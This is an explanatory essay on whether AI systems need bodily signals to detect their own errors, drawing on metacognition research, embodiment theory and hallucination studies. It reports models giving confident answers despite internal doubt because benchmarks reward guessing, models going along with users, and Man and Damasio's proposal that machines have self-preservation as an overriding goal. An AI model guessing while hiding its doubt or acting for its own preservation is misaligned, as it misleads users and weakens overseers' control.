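# Does an AI system need a body, or signals like a body's, to detect its own errors?

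## What self-monitoring is, and what counts as feedback from a body

Self-monitoring is a system's tracking of the quality of its own processing or output. Yeung and Summerfield observed in *Metacognition in human decision-making* (2012) that people often know they have made a mistake before anyone tells them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce fluent text that is sometimes false, and it would help users a lot if the models could flag the false parts. Some researchers doubt that a system without a body can do this well, or at all. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that today's models lack "internal embodiment", a persistent modelling of the agent's own internal state. In animals, this includes the sensing that keeps the body within its limits. But Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs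 Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, report internal error signals in language models that have no body.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. If a user then asks whether the model is sure, it may withdraw the date or defend it.

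A model that backs down whenever anyone asks would also withdraw a correct date, without having detected any error. So it helps to separate four abilities that "self-monitoring" tends to combine.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a batch of answers, so it can't be judged from a single date. Error detection is registering that a particular answer, such as 3 July, is wrong. Self-correction is replacing that answer with a better one. This can be far harder, because ruling out 3 July still leaves 364 dates in an ordinary year, and a system that is excellent at rejecting wrong birthdays could still be very bad at supplying right ones. The remaining ability is noticing incoherence, which is a conflict among one's own statements. Anyone who sees the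 three dates side by side can tell that at least two are wrong without knowing anything about Kalai, but the model gave each date in a separate attempt and never had them side by side. If it had given 3 July every time, its answers would have been coherent and still wrong.

A system may also have an error signal without reporting it. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing maximises the score. A model optimised for such tests might have some internal sign that 3 July is doubtful and give the date anyway. A confident wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the system had no error signal.

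If the user replies that the date is wrong, or a search tool returns the right one, external feedback has revealed the error without any self-monitoring. Feedback from a body is harder to classify, because it comes from inside the organism but outside the process that chose the answer.

### Signals from a body

Interoception is the sensing and regulation of the body's internal condition. Ueno, Kimura and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of interoception in emotion, cognition, and mental health*, include heartbeat, breathing and gut activity in what it covers, and note that the term once meant little more than sensation from the internal organs. The review *Functional and molecular insights into muscle proprioceptors* describes proprioception as providing information on the position and movement of the limbs, and on tension, effort and balance. It adds that people seldom notice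 this sense, although losing it badly impairs movement.

An efference copy originates in the brain rather than the body. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends sensory areas a signal, derived from that command, that predicts the resulting sensations. *A primer on corollary discharges* treats "efference copy" and "corollary discharge" as near-synonyms, although "efference copy" originally meant a literal duplicate of the command. The classic demonstration used blowflies. A fly turns by reflex to follow a moving scene, but the reflex does not fire when the fly turns of its own accord, even though the scene sweeps across its eyes in the same way. The German researchers von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed in 1950 that the fly subtracts the visual motion it expects its own movement to cause from the motion it sees. In an experiment recounted in *A History of Corollary Discharge*,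 they rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the visual motion, and the fly kept circling once it had started to turn. Subtraction would explain this result, because the expected motion would no longer cancel the reversed visual motion.

The efference copy is hard to classify as bodily feedback, because it needs a motor system but no sensation. A typist whose finger is heading for the wrong key could in principle detect the error before the finger lands, by comparing the command sent with the action intended. If people catch errors this way, they are using mechanisms that evolved for moving a body, but without waiting for feedback from it. Someone who argues that AI systems need bodily feedback therefore cannot simply count such cases as support.

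A machine's body can be physical or simulated. A robot has a physical body, with sensors in its joints and a battery that runs down. A simulated body exists only inside a program, such as the physics engine MuJoCo, which computes how jointed limbs move. An agent that controls a simulated body can receive feedback about joint angles and contact forces that works much like proprioception.

The loosest case is an internal variable that functions like a bodily signal but has no limb or organ behind it, real or simulated. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, defines artificial interoception by what a signal does, regardless of its physical source. Candidates include energy supply, heat load and estimates of the system's own uncertainty. To qualify, such a variable must represent the system's condition relative to the limits within which it can keep working, influence which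 actions the system chooses, and take part in loops that bring the system back within those limits. Anything less is "passive telemetry", such as a server logging its processor temperature. The server would come closer to interoception if it planned its work to avoid overheating.

If any internal estimate of uncertainty counted as interoception, the claim that error detection needs interoception would mean only that a system needs some signal about itself to judge itself, which hardly anyone would dispute. Candia-Rivera's conditions rule out that reading because they exclude a confidence signal that regulates nothing. But a machine with no body could still meet them, and a result about such a machine would provide little evidence about whether flesh or motors matter.

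### What "needed" can mean

Claims that error detection needs a body vary in strength. The impossibility claim is that no system could detect its own errors without bodily signals. The learning claim is that a system needs such signals to learn to detect its errors, but might still detect them if it later lost the signals. The benefit claim is only that bodily signals improve error detection.

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, draws similar distinctions about thought. He separates the thesis that thinking requires a capacity to sense now from the thesis that it requires having had one at some time, and he counts interoception and proprioception among the senses. He also separates claims about humans from claims about all possible thinkers. He notes that Aristotle and Aquinas accepted that humans cannot think without ever having sensed, but made an exception for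 angels. Likewise, a finding that people need their heartbeat to notice mistakes would not show that a machine needs one.

Each claim has to be tested against different evidence. One bodiless system that reliably tells its right answers from its wrong ones would refute the impossibility claim. It would also count against the learning claim, though a defender could reply that language models acquire the skill second-hand, from text by people who had bodies. Testing the learning claim in humans requires people who never had bodily feeling, rather than patients who lost it as adults. Even those cases can only be partial, because Chalmers knows of no human who has lacked every sense, bodily senses included, from birth.

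Evidence against the impossibility claim, however strong, does not bear on the benefit claim. Drivers can park without a reversing camera, but they might still have fewer collisions with one. To test the benefit claim, researchers need to compare systems that differ only in the bodily signal and measure how well each detects its own errors.

One could also defend the impossibility claim by defining "real" error detection to exclude anything a bodiless system does. Chalmers considers a similar argument about thought, which says that thinking has a hidden essence tied to sensing, so a machine without senses merely "schminks". He replies that a machine that schminks would be on a par with a human who thinks. The reply is easier for error detection, because an experimenter can count how often a system correctly tells its wrong answers from its right ones.

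### Where a system's confidence could come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the text so far. The program then chooses either the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or a random one, with more probable tokens chosen more often, which is called sampling. It adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, though researchers usually add the logarithms instead.

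The network computes those probabilities from the input through intermediate numbers called activations. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, passes 5,376 of them from each layer to the next at every token position. They don't appear in the text, but a researcher who runs the model can record them. So there are at least two places to look for a sign of error: the token probabilities, which produced the answer, and the activations, which may hold information that the answer does not show.

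Token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is, and truth is a different matter. Kalai and colleagues nonetheless found a firm link between the two. They turn a model into a judge of validity by a simple rule: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. They then test this judge on a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors, and prove that

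rate at which the model produces errors ≥ 2 × (rate at which the judge misclassifies) − correction terms,

where the correction terms are small for matters like birthdays, on which wrong statements vastly outnumber right ones. A birthday that appears nowhere in the training text leaves the judge with nothing to go on, and the model, before any later refinement, will tend to invent one. The theorem concerns how often models err, not whether they notice. But the judge draws on the very probabilities that write the text, and there is a general argument that a critic of that sort is badly placed to find fault.

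The argument comes from the psychology of decisions. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, imagine a viewer who must say whether a pattern is moving left or right. The viewer's brain receives a noisy internal signal X, and the viewer answers "right" if X is above zero and "left" otherwise. In a first-order model, confidence comes from that same X. Code the two directions as −1 and +1, make them equally likely, and let the noise be Gaussian with variance σ². Bayes' rule then gives

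confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X|/σ²)).

Since |X| is never negative, confidence never falls below 0.5. Suppose the pattern moves left but noise pushes X to +0.05. The viewer wrongly answers "right", with a confidence of about 0.52 if σ = 1. The viewer can feel unsure but cannot conclude that "left" was the better answer, because the viewer would have answered "left" if the signal had favoured it.

Kumaran and colleagues extend the argument to language models. Under greedy decoding, a model gives the answer its token probabilities favour, so if those probabilities are also its only measure of confidence, it cannot conclude that it erred. When there are many options, however, it could infer that its answer is probably wrong, because even the likeliest birthday, for example, might have a probability of only 5%. A first-order system can therefore be well calibrated and even mark its doubtful answers,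 but it cannot rank another answer above the one it gave.

Disagreement requires further information. In what Fleming and Daw call the postdecisional model, new evidence arrives after the choice and can push confidence below 0.5. Their more general second-order model has two signals, one that drives the choice and one that informs the confidence, each with its own noise and with a correlation ρ between them. In their illustration, an actor makes the choice, and an onlooker who has seen the same pattern with different noise judges whether the actor was right. On this view, self-evaluation is the same calculation within one person. The onlooker catches most errors when the second signal is precise and only weakly correlated with the first. As ρ approaches 1, with equal noise, the two signals become identical and error detection disappears.

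The choice itself is also evidence of whether it was right. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, the second signal is neutral, but the onlooker's confidence is about 0.7, because its estimate takes into account that the actor is usually right. They cite as support an anagram experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people's confidence ratings distinguished right decisions from wrong ones better when given after the decision than before it. A language model also has its finished answer to look back on, so this benefit of acting first may not depend on having a body.

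Fleming and Daw do not mention a body in their second-order model. They leave open whether the second signal comes from a parallel pathway, from the same neurons at a later moment, or from a noisy reading of the first signal. The model is therefore a neutral way to state the dispute. Both sides can accept that a system needs a partly independent signal to overrule its own answer, but they disagree about whether that signal has to come from a body.

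### Measuring error detection

In a hypothetical example, a system answers 100 questions, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly. It then reviews each answer and accepts or rejects it.

| | Accepts on review | Rejects on review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76 (95%) | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 10 (50%) | 10 | 20 |

The review reaches the correct verdict on 86 answers out of 100. That sounds good until one notices that a system which accepted everything, and so detected no errors at all, would score 80. Psychologists therefore prefer d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which compares the two acceptance rates:

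d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.50) ≈ 1.64 − 0 = 1.64.

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A system that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a d′ of 0. This is true of both the chatbot that always backs down and the one that never does.

The measure d′ is meant to capture how well a system tells right answers from wrong ones, regardless of any general leaning towards "yes". Kumaran and colleagues measured a d′ of 1.67 for Gemma, almost the same as in the example, though Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. A user who looked only at the wrong answers it accepted would have thought Gemma much worse. However, d′ does not remove the effect of this leaning perfectly, because the formula assumes two bell curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition*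 that this assumption is usually tolerable for judgements about the outside world but highly doubtful for judgements about one's own answers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require that assumption. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. In the example, with acceptance as the only score, the AUROC is 0.725.

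Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, taken over groups of answers with similar confidence. A good calibration error doesn't guarantee a good AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose the same system had put 50 of its answers at 90% confidence and 50 at 80%, and 40 in each group were right. The gaps are 10 points and 0, so the calibration error is low, at 0.05, but the AUROC is 0.5, which means the confidence scores don't help identify the wrong answers. In an opposite example from Fleming and Lau, a person gets 60% of the questions right, and puts every right answer at 90% and every wrong one at 80%. The calibration error is high, at 0.38, but the AUROC is 1, the maximum.

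*The future of metacognition research* notes that AUROC also depends on how hard the questions are, so the same person will usually seem better at spotting errors on an easy task than on a hard one. This matters most for the benefit claim. If a robot that senses its own limbs flags its mistakes better than one that doesn't, it may have a better error signal, or the extra sense may just have made the task easier. A comparison can't separate these explanations unless the two robots are matched for accuracy.

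## The case that an AI system needs internal states like a body's

A living body has to keep its temperature, blood glucose and water within narrow ranges, or it dies. Kadambi and colleagues argue that data from the body therefore differ in kind from data about the outside world, because the organism's survival depends on them directly. The temperature of a street can vary by 30 degrees without harming the people who walk down it, but a core body temperature 5 degrees too high can kill. They use predictive processing, a theory in which the brain keeps predicting its incoming signals and works to reduce the mismatch. On this account, the brain has to revise its predictions about the body less readily than its predictions about the street, and act to make them come true.

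Bodily states also persist, and they regulate behaviour. Signals travel from the organs through the spinal cord and vagus nerve to the brainstem, then to the insula and anterior cingulate, areas of the cortex that combine them into a map of the body's condition. Signals sent back to the body keep that condition within range. A person who is tired during one task is still tired at the start of the next, and the tiredness affects what they notice and remember. In *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body.'*, UCLA Health's press release about the version of the paper in the journal *Neuron*, Kadambi calls the body "a kind of built-in safety system" that registers uncertainty as well as exhaustion.

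According to Kadambi and colleagues, nothing plays this role in current multimodal large language models, which take in images or sound as well as text. Encoders turn the input into numbers, which a language model processes to produce an answer. Some models write out intermediate steps first, but Kadambi and colleagues regard these "chains of thought" as a way of optimising a sequence, not of monitoring a state. They acknowledge that a model can attend to earlier tokens and activations within a limited window. That is a form of memory, but no quantity in it has to stay within limits for the model to keep running.

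Marco Iacoboni, one of the paper's two senior authors, stated the conclusion about errors more plainly than the preprint does when he told UCLA Health that a system that faces no consequences itself has "no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors", and none to stay consistent or resist manipulation. The University of Southern California, where several of the authors work, described a practical benefit in McNulty (2026), *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world*, saying that a model with internal embodiment would delay answering or look for more information instead of giving its best but wrong guess.

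Iacoboni's sentence is about avoiding errors, and a system might detect an error yet have no reason to avoid it. The argument supports a conclusion about detection only if the state of the body is linked to whether an answer is correct, and low blood sugar, for example, carries no information about whether Adam Kalai was born in July.

### Somatic markers and machines that can be harmed

Antonio Damasio, who also co-wrote the paper, proposed such a link in the 1990s. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, when a choice turns out badly and produces a bodily reaction, such as a racing heart or a tight stomach, the brain learns to associate that kind of choice with that reaction. When the person later faces a similar choice, some of the reaction returns, often before any deliberate reasoning, and steers them away. An accountant who once signed off a wrong total might feel uneasy about a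 similar column of figures before finding anything wrong with it.

On this theory, a bodily signal can carry information about correctness because past outcomes have linked it to certain kinds of choice. It could then serve as the partly independent second signal that a system needs to overrule its own answer. This is the best case for bodily error detection that I can reconstruct from the theory, but the information in the signal still comes from past outcomes.

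An accountant's unease is useful only because it reflects an earlier wrong total, and the body carries that information. Damasio himself allowed for an "as-if" loop, in which the brain represents a bodily reaction without the body going through it. A defender of the bodily view can reply that a brain could only imitate reactions it had first learned from a real body. That reply supports the claim that bodily signals are needed to learn to detect errors, but not that every system needs them to detect errors.

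*Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019) applies the idea to machines. Engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio, both neuroscientists, ask whose goals these are. They propose that an intelligent agent should have an overriding goal of its own, self-preservation. To design machines that could pursue this goal, they draw on soft robotics, which builds robots from flexible materials. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes the proposed machine as a robot that can sense peril to its own existence. Man and Damasio hope that such machines might come to "care about what they do or think" and gain a new way to evaluate their behaviour.

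A machine of this kind would judge its behaviour by the effect on itself, but an answer can be false without harming the system that gives it. A talking robot uses about as much charge to state a false birthday as a true one. Its designer could drain the battery a little after every wrong answer, but this would require external feedback about which answers were wrong, the same information that an ordinary training penalty requires.

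The neuropsychologist Mark Solms comes closer to a claim about errors in *The Hidden Spring* (2021), where he describes feeling as felt uncertainty. An animal in a familiar situation can rely on reflex and habit, but when it can't predict whether its actions will meet its needs, it feels this, and the feeling guides what it does next. On this account, the animal feels how far it can trust its own predictions, and a self-monitoring system has to track something very similar. But even if Solms is right about animals, it doesn't follow that a system that computes its uncertainty without feeling it would catch fewer mistakes. Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris make a related case in *Being a beast machine* (2018), but about the experience of being an embodied self rather than the detection of errors.

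### What the point-light displays test

Kadambi and colleagues illustrate the shortcomings of current models with point-light displays, which mark a person's main joints with about a dozen dots. People see a human figure at once. Gemini 2.0, a Google model, described the dots as a constellation. Two other versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, did much better with the same upright figure, but rotating it by 20 degrees disrupted the performance of every model the researchers tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

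The models failed to see a person in the dots, but this doesn't show whether they had any sign that they were wrong. A test of self-monitoring would have compared their confidence in right and wrong answers. A model could mistake every rotated figure for a constellation and still mark each answer as doubtful, while one that recognised nearly all the figures could be just as confident in its few mistakes.

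The displays are fairly weak evidence even about perception. Some models handled the upright figure even though they had no more of a body than the one that failed, and the authors expect further training and better architectures to deal with such limitations. UCLA Health attributes the human advantage to a lifetime of bodily experience, but adds that even newborns can recognise the figure. Newborns have had only the limited bodily experience of moving in the womb.

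Kadambi and colleagues also cite small studies in which neural networks became better at a classification task by also learning to predict their own internal representations. This is some evidence that a self-model can be useful. However, the networks improved at classification rather than at catching errors, and they had no bodily needs to regulate.

The authors concede that self-criticism is an extremely useful ability, which developers have used to reach correct answers through argument. But a model that reviews its previous answer can read that answer as text, so it needs no estimate of its own internal state. If so, a system without internal embodiment can detect at least some of its own errors, which contradicts the claim that this is impossible. It doesn't contradict the narrower claim that such a system can criticise its own answers only as it would criticise someone else's.

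Their proposed tests would not settle whether an AI system needs internal states like a body's to detect its own errors. In the test closest to bodily regulation, a model has an internal energy level or temperature that changes over time, and it has to keep this stable by "resting" or finding "food", even when that conflicts with its task. A model could do this very well and still be no better at noticing that it has given a false birthday.

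According to UCLA Health, the system would not have to copy biology. Persistent internal signals that track uncertainty, processing load and confidence would be enough, provided they shape its output. This makes the proposal easier to build, but it also narrows the disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues already report internal error signals in language models, so the remaining dispute is whether such signals must persist and regulate behaviour. Persistence could help, since a model that kept a record of getting four birthdays wrong would have grounds to doubt its answer about a fifth. But such a record is a kind of memory, and it would work just as well in a system that nothing could harm.

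### Guessing as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation for overconfident answers is that developers train and select models on tests that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score "I don't know" below a flawed answer.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. Yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the model that makes more errors.

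Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students, who guess on multiple-choice tests and bluff in written exams. This comparison counts against Iacoboni's argument, because students have bodies and still give confident answers they don't believe when the marking rewards it.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists the guessing account and two other explanations of hallucination that don't involve a body. One is that human raters, whose judgements developers use in training, prefer answers that agree with them. The other is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid false output on every possible input. If the proof is sound, it presumably also applies to a language model with simulated hunger.

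Kalai and colleagues propose a remedy: put the marking scheme in the question. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence that the examiner wants the model to have before it answers. If the model's chance of being right is q, then

expected score for answering = q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when q is greater than t. Suppose t is 0.75, so that a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, a slip that the journal version corrects.) A model that is 60% likely to be right can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to abstain. At 80% it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and should answer. The same calculation for other penalties gives:

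| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Their prompts expressed the stakes as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentives as a penalty for wrong answers. The models abstained more often as the stakes rose. When the prompt did not mention scoring, Grok 4 got 49% of the questions right and, to judge from its scores, about 47% wrong, for a net score of 0.02 with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. When the prompt stated the stakes, its net score rose to 0.22. Abstaining at random would have lowered the score, because it would have removed the same proportion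 of right and wrong answers. Grok 4 probably had some sign of which answers were doubtful, but did not use it until the prompt gave credit for abstaining.

With the higher penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three-quarters of their answers were right. A defender of the embodied view could fairly say that a sentence about points gives a model little at stake. But these models had already been through a process that, according to Kalai, rewards guessing, and one line in a prompt may not undo that. A better test would be to impose the penalty during training.

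Wu and colleagues made an early attempt to do this, but the model's rate of false answers hardly changed with the confidence target in the prompt. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to the training arithmetic. The method samples several answers to each question, scores them, subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely. Suppose half the sampled answers are right and half wrong. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, the scores are 1 and −3, the average is −1 and the standard deviation is 2, so the results are +1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the division removes the effect of the larger penalty and the results are again +1 and −1.

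He and colleagues left out the division, so the results in this example become ±2 and ±5. They also scaled down the rewards for high targets as training went on, to stop the largest penalties from dominating. As they raised the target from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which Qwen3-4B, a small model, abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. These results show that a penalty set by trainers can make a model without a body withhold many of its doubtful answers.

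### Whose cost is it?

Those who think an AI system needs signals like a body's reply that the trainer applies such a penalty and the system has none of its own. After training, nobody deducts points, and a false answer to a user has no consequences for the model. Kadambi told McNulty that today's AI systems have "no built-in costs or disincentives". Even Kalai and colleagues contrast models with people, who learn the value of admitting uncertainty "in the school of hard knocks". For example, someone who invents a friend's birthday is soon embarrassed by the mistake.

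An animal's mistakes can harm it throughout its life, while a released model usually no longer faces consequences for its own. That difference may well be enough to say that the animal has an intrinsic reason to avoid errors and the model has none. The origin of the consequences can't be what matters, because animals did not choose theirs either. Evolution set the limits on their body temperature, for example.

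In the rule above, a system answers when its confidence, q, is greater than t, the level of confidence that an answer needs. The stakes determine t, but error detection depends on whether q tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A quiz contestant who stands to lose £1,000 for a mistake will answer fewer questions than one who stands to lose £1, but the larger sum does not by itself make her better at recognising which of her answers are wrong. In signal detection terms, raising the stakes changes the threshold but not the AUROC.

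A model can have a useful error signal and still be poor at holding back wrong answers. *CalibraRL* (2026) studied models that answer using retrieved documents and found that accuracy tended to rise with confidence, so confidence was informative about correctness. But the calibration error was 0.318, and many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. A bodily penalty for errors might make such a model more cautious, but so might a training penalty or simply a higher confidence threshold for answering.

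Stakes can still improve error detection indirectly. The contestant with £1,000 at risk may recheck her reasoning and find evidence she missed the first time. Over time, harmful mistakes also give an animal reason to learn which of its judgements to trust. This is the most plausible way for vulnerability to help, and it supports the claim that bodily signals are useful, but not that they are necessary. A trainer's penalty can create the same pressure during training, and a body could maintain it afterwards. But a system can learn about its errors from lasting harm only if those errors lead to harm, and a false birthday has no consequences until somebody acts on it or knows the right date.

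## The case that errors show only in contact with the world

A model isn't harmed when it gives a wrong birthday, but a system can learn of a mistake without being harmed. Some philosophers and neuroscientists require only that the system can act and then sense what happened, not that it has a body with needs. A robot that nothing could harm would still find out that a door was locked when it pushed the door and it stayed shut.

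Put in terms of errors, their argument is that a system has to act on the world and sense the result to find its own errors, because an error is a mismatch between what the system expected and what happened. A system that handles only text can compare one piece of text with another, which shows whether the two agree but not whether either is true. For example, someone who wants to know whether a museum is open on Mondays can consult two guidebooks, but if both copied the same outdated hours, they will agree and both be wrong. Going there on a Monday would show whether it is open.

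### Words defined by other words

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a formal system could have meanings of their own, not just the meanings people read into them. Someone who speaks no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary can look up a word, but each definition leads only to more Chinese words. Harnad proposed grounding category names in sensory representations, from the bottom up. For example, a system might connect "red" and "round" to what its camera picks up, then build its notion of a tomato from them.

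Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), applied the problem to language models. They treat meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. The intent concerns something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system which learns only by predicting text cannot learn the pairing, however much text it has.

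Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable and, without knowing any English, becomes very good at predicting B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can praise the idea without arousing suspicion, because B often did the same. But when a bear chases A and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

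The octopus could compare texts and notice that a reply was unlike anything B had ever written, but it could not notice that a catapult built to its instructions would drop the coconut instead of launching it.

However, Bender and Koller's argument is about meaning, and they warn against confusing what a speaker intends with what is true, since speakers can be mistaken. Their argument extends to errors only if a system must know what a sentence means before it can register that the sentence is false, which is doubtful. A clerk who knows no Finnish but has ten thousand marked exam papers in Finnish could learn that answers with certain features, such as crossings-out near the end, tend to be wrong. The clerk could then pick out wrong answers in a new pile better than chance, but only by relying on marks from somebody who could read the papers.

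The argument is also limited to what Bender and Koller call a "language model", a system trained only to predict strings of text. They say it does not cover systems that learn from further tasks, such as reading-comprehension tests with marked answers. Today's chatbots go through a lot of further training of that sort.

Images supply another part of what text lacks, without requiring a system to act. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* tested whether models that take in images pick up sensory details that a description implies but doesn't state, and found that they were sensitive to implied colour and shape but not to size, orientation or volume. So grounding can be partial, and a model might catch a mistake about an object's colour but miss one about its size, though the studies did not test whether the models noticed mistakes.

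### Reaching for a cup

The demand for action comes from active inference, a theory that builds on the predictive processing described earlier. The textbook *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* describes two ways an organism can reduce the mismatch between prediction and sensation. It can revise the prediction or change the world to match it. A person who expects a warm kitchen and finds a cold one can accept that the heating is off or go and turn it on.

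In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues use the theory to contrast organisms with generative AI. An organism has to predict and control how its actions will change what it senses, so every action tests its model of the world. They regard this as essential to genuine understanding and call the models that generative AI learns "passive". The philosopher Andy Clark, one of the paper's five authors, makes the point for a wider audience in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024), where he compares a text model to someone who has a huge library of past experiments but cannot run any of their own. He adds that acting helps to separate causes from correlations. For example, seeing his cat is correlated with seeing his furniture, whereas treading on the cat's tail causes a scratch.

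The mechanism that this argument relies on is often called a comparator. When a person reaches for a cup, it works roughly as follows, with invented distances:

1. The brain sends the arm a command to move the hand 30 cm forward.
2. From a copy of that command, the brain predicts what it will sense: the hand 30 cm away and the handle against the fingers.
3. The eyes, joints and skin send back what happened. The hand is 26 cm away and the fingers touch nothing.
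4. The brain compares the prediction with the sensation and finds a difference of 4 cm.
5. It sends a further command to cover the 4 cm. If the hand keeps falling short on later reaches, the brain also changes how it converts distances into commands.

In a real reach these steps overlap, and the brain makes corrections while the hand is still moving.

A difference between prediction and sensation can come from an outside event rather than a person's own error. If somebody jogs the table while a person is reaching for a cup, the reach fails because the cup has moved. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, note that even simple organisms use corollary discharge, a signal derived from the motor command, to distinguish effects they caused from outside events.

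The comparator also misses errors when the resulting sensations match the prediction. A woman who picks up a colleague's coffee by mistake feels the weight and warm handle she expected, and learns of the mistake only when she tastes sugar. The comparator checks whether an action went as intended, so it cannot detect a mistake in the intention itself.

A language model goes through something similar during training. It predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. This tests the model against what people wrote. If most of the pages that give an actor's birthday have copied the same wrong date, a model that learns that date will predict those pages better than one that learns the right date. The claim that text can test only agreement is therefore correct for this kind of training, and the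 model will learn a mistake more firmly if it is more widespread.

### Reviewing an answer without outside help

If the argument is right, a model that reviews its own answer with no new information should gain very little. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on the models of that time in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked a model a question, then had it review its answer for problems and answer again, for up to two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts).

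In one version of the experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model went on to another round only if it was still wrong. In the other version, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers, and the final column shows the result after two rounds.

| Model and test | First answer | Reviews that stop at a right answer | Reviews without outside help |
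|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose when the researchers supplied the stopping signal and fell when they withheld it. Some of the drops are small. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions from each of the first two sets, so the drop from 82 to 80 is a difference of four questions.

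Almost all of GPT-3.5's improvement with outside help on CommonSenseQA could have come from being told which answers were wrong. Each question has five options. After a wrong first answer, someone who knew nothing but was told whether each guess was wrong could pick at random from the remaining options, and would find the right one within two more attempts with probability 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2. GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first, so random guessing would have raised its score by about 12 points, to 88%. Its actual score with outside help was 89.7%.

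The wording of the review instruction also affected the results. Asking a model to find the problems in an answer implies that there are some, and a model that tends to go along with its user will report them even if the answer is correct. Huang and colleagues tried a more neutral instruction on GPT-4-Turbo: "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." After two rounds, its score had fallen by half a percentage point on each of two tests, or one question in 200. With the same wording, Llama-2, a weaker model from Meta, lost about 20 points on both tests. None of the instructions improved scores.

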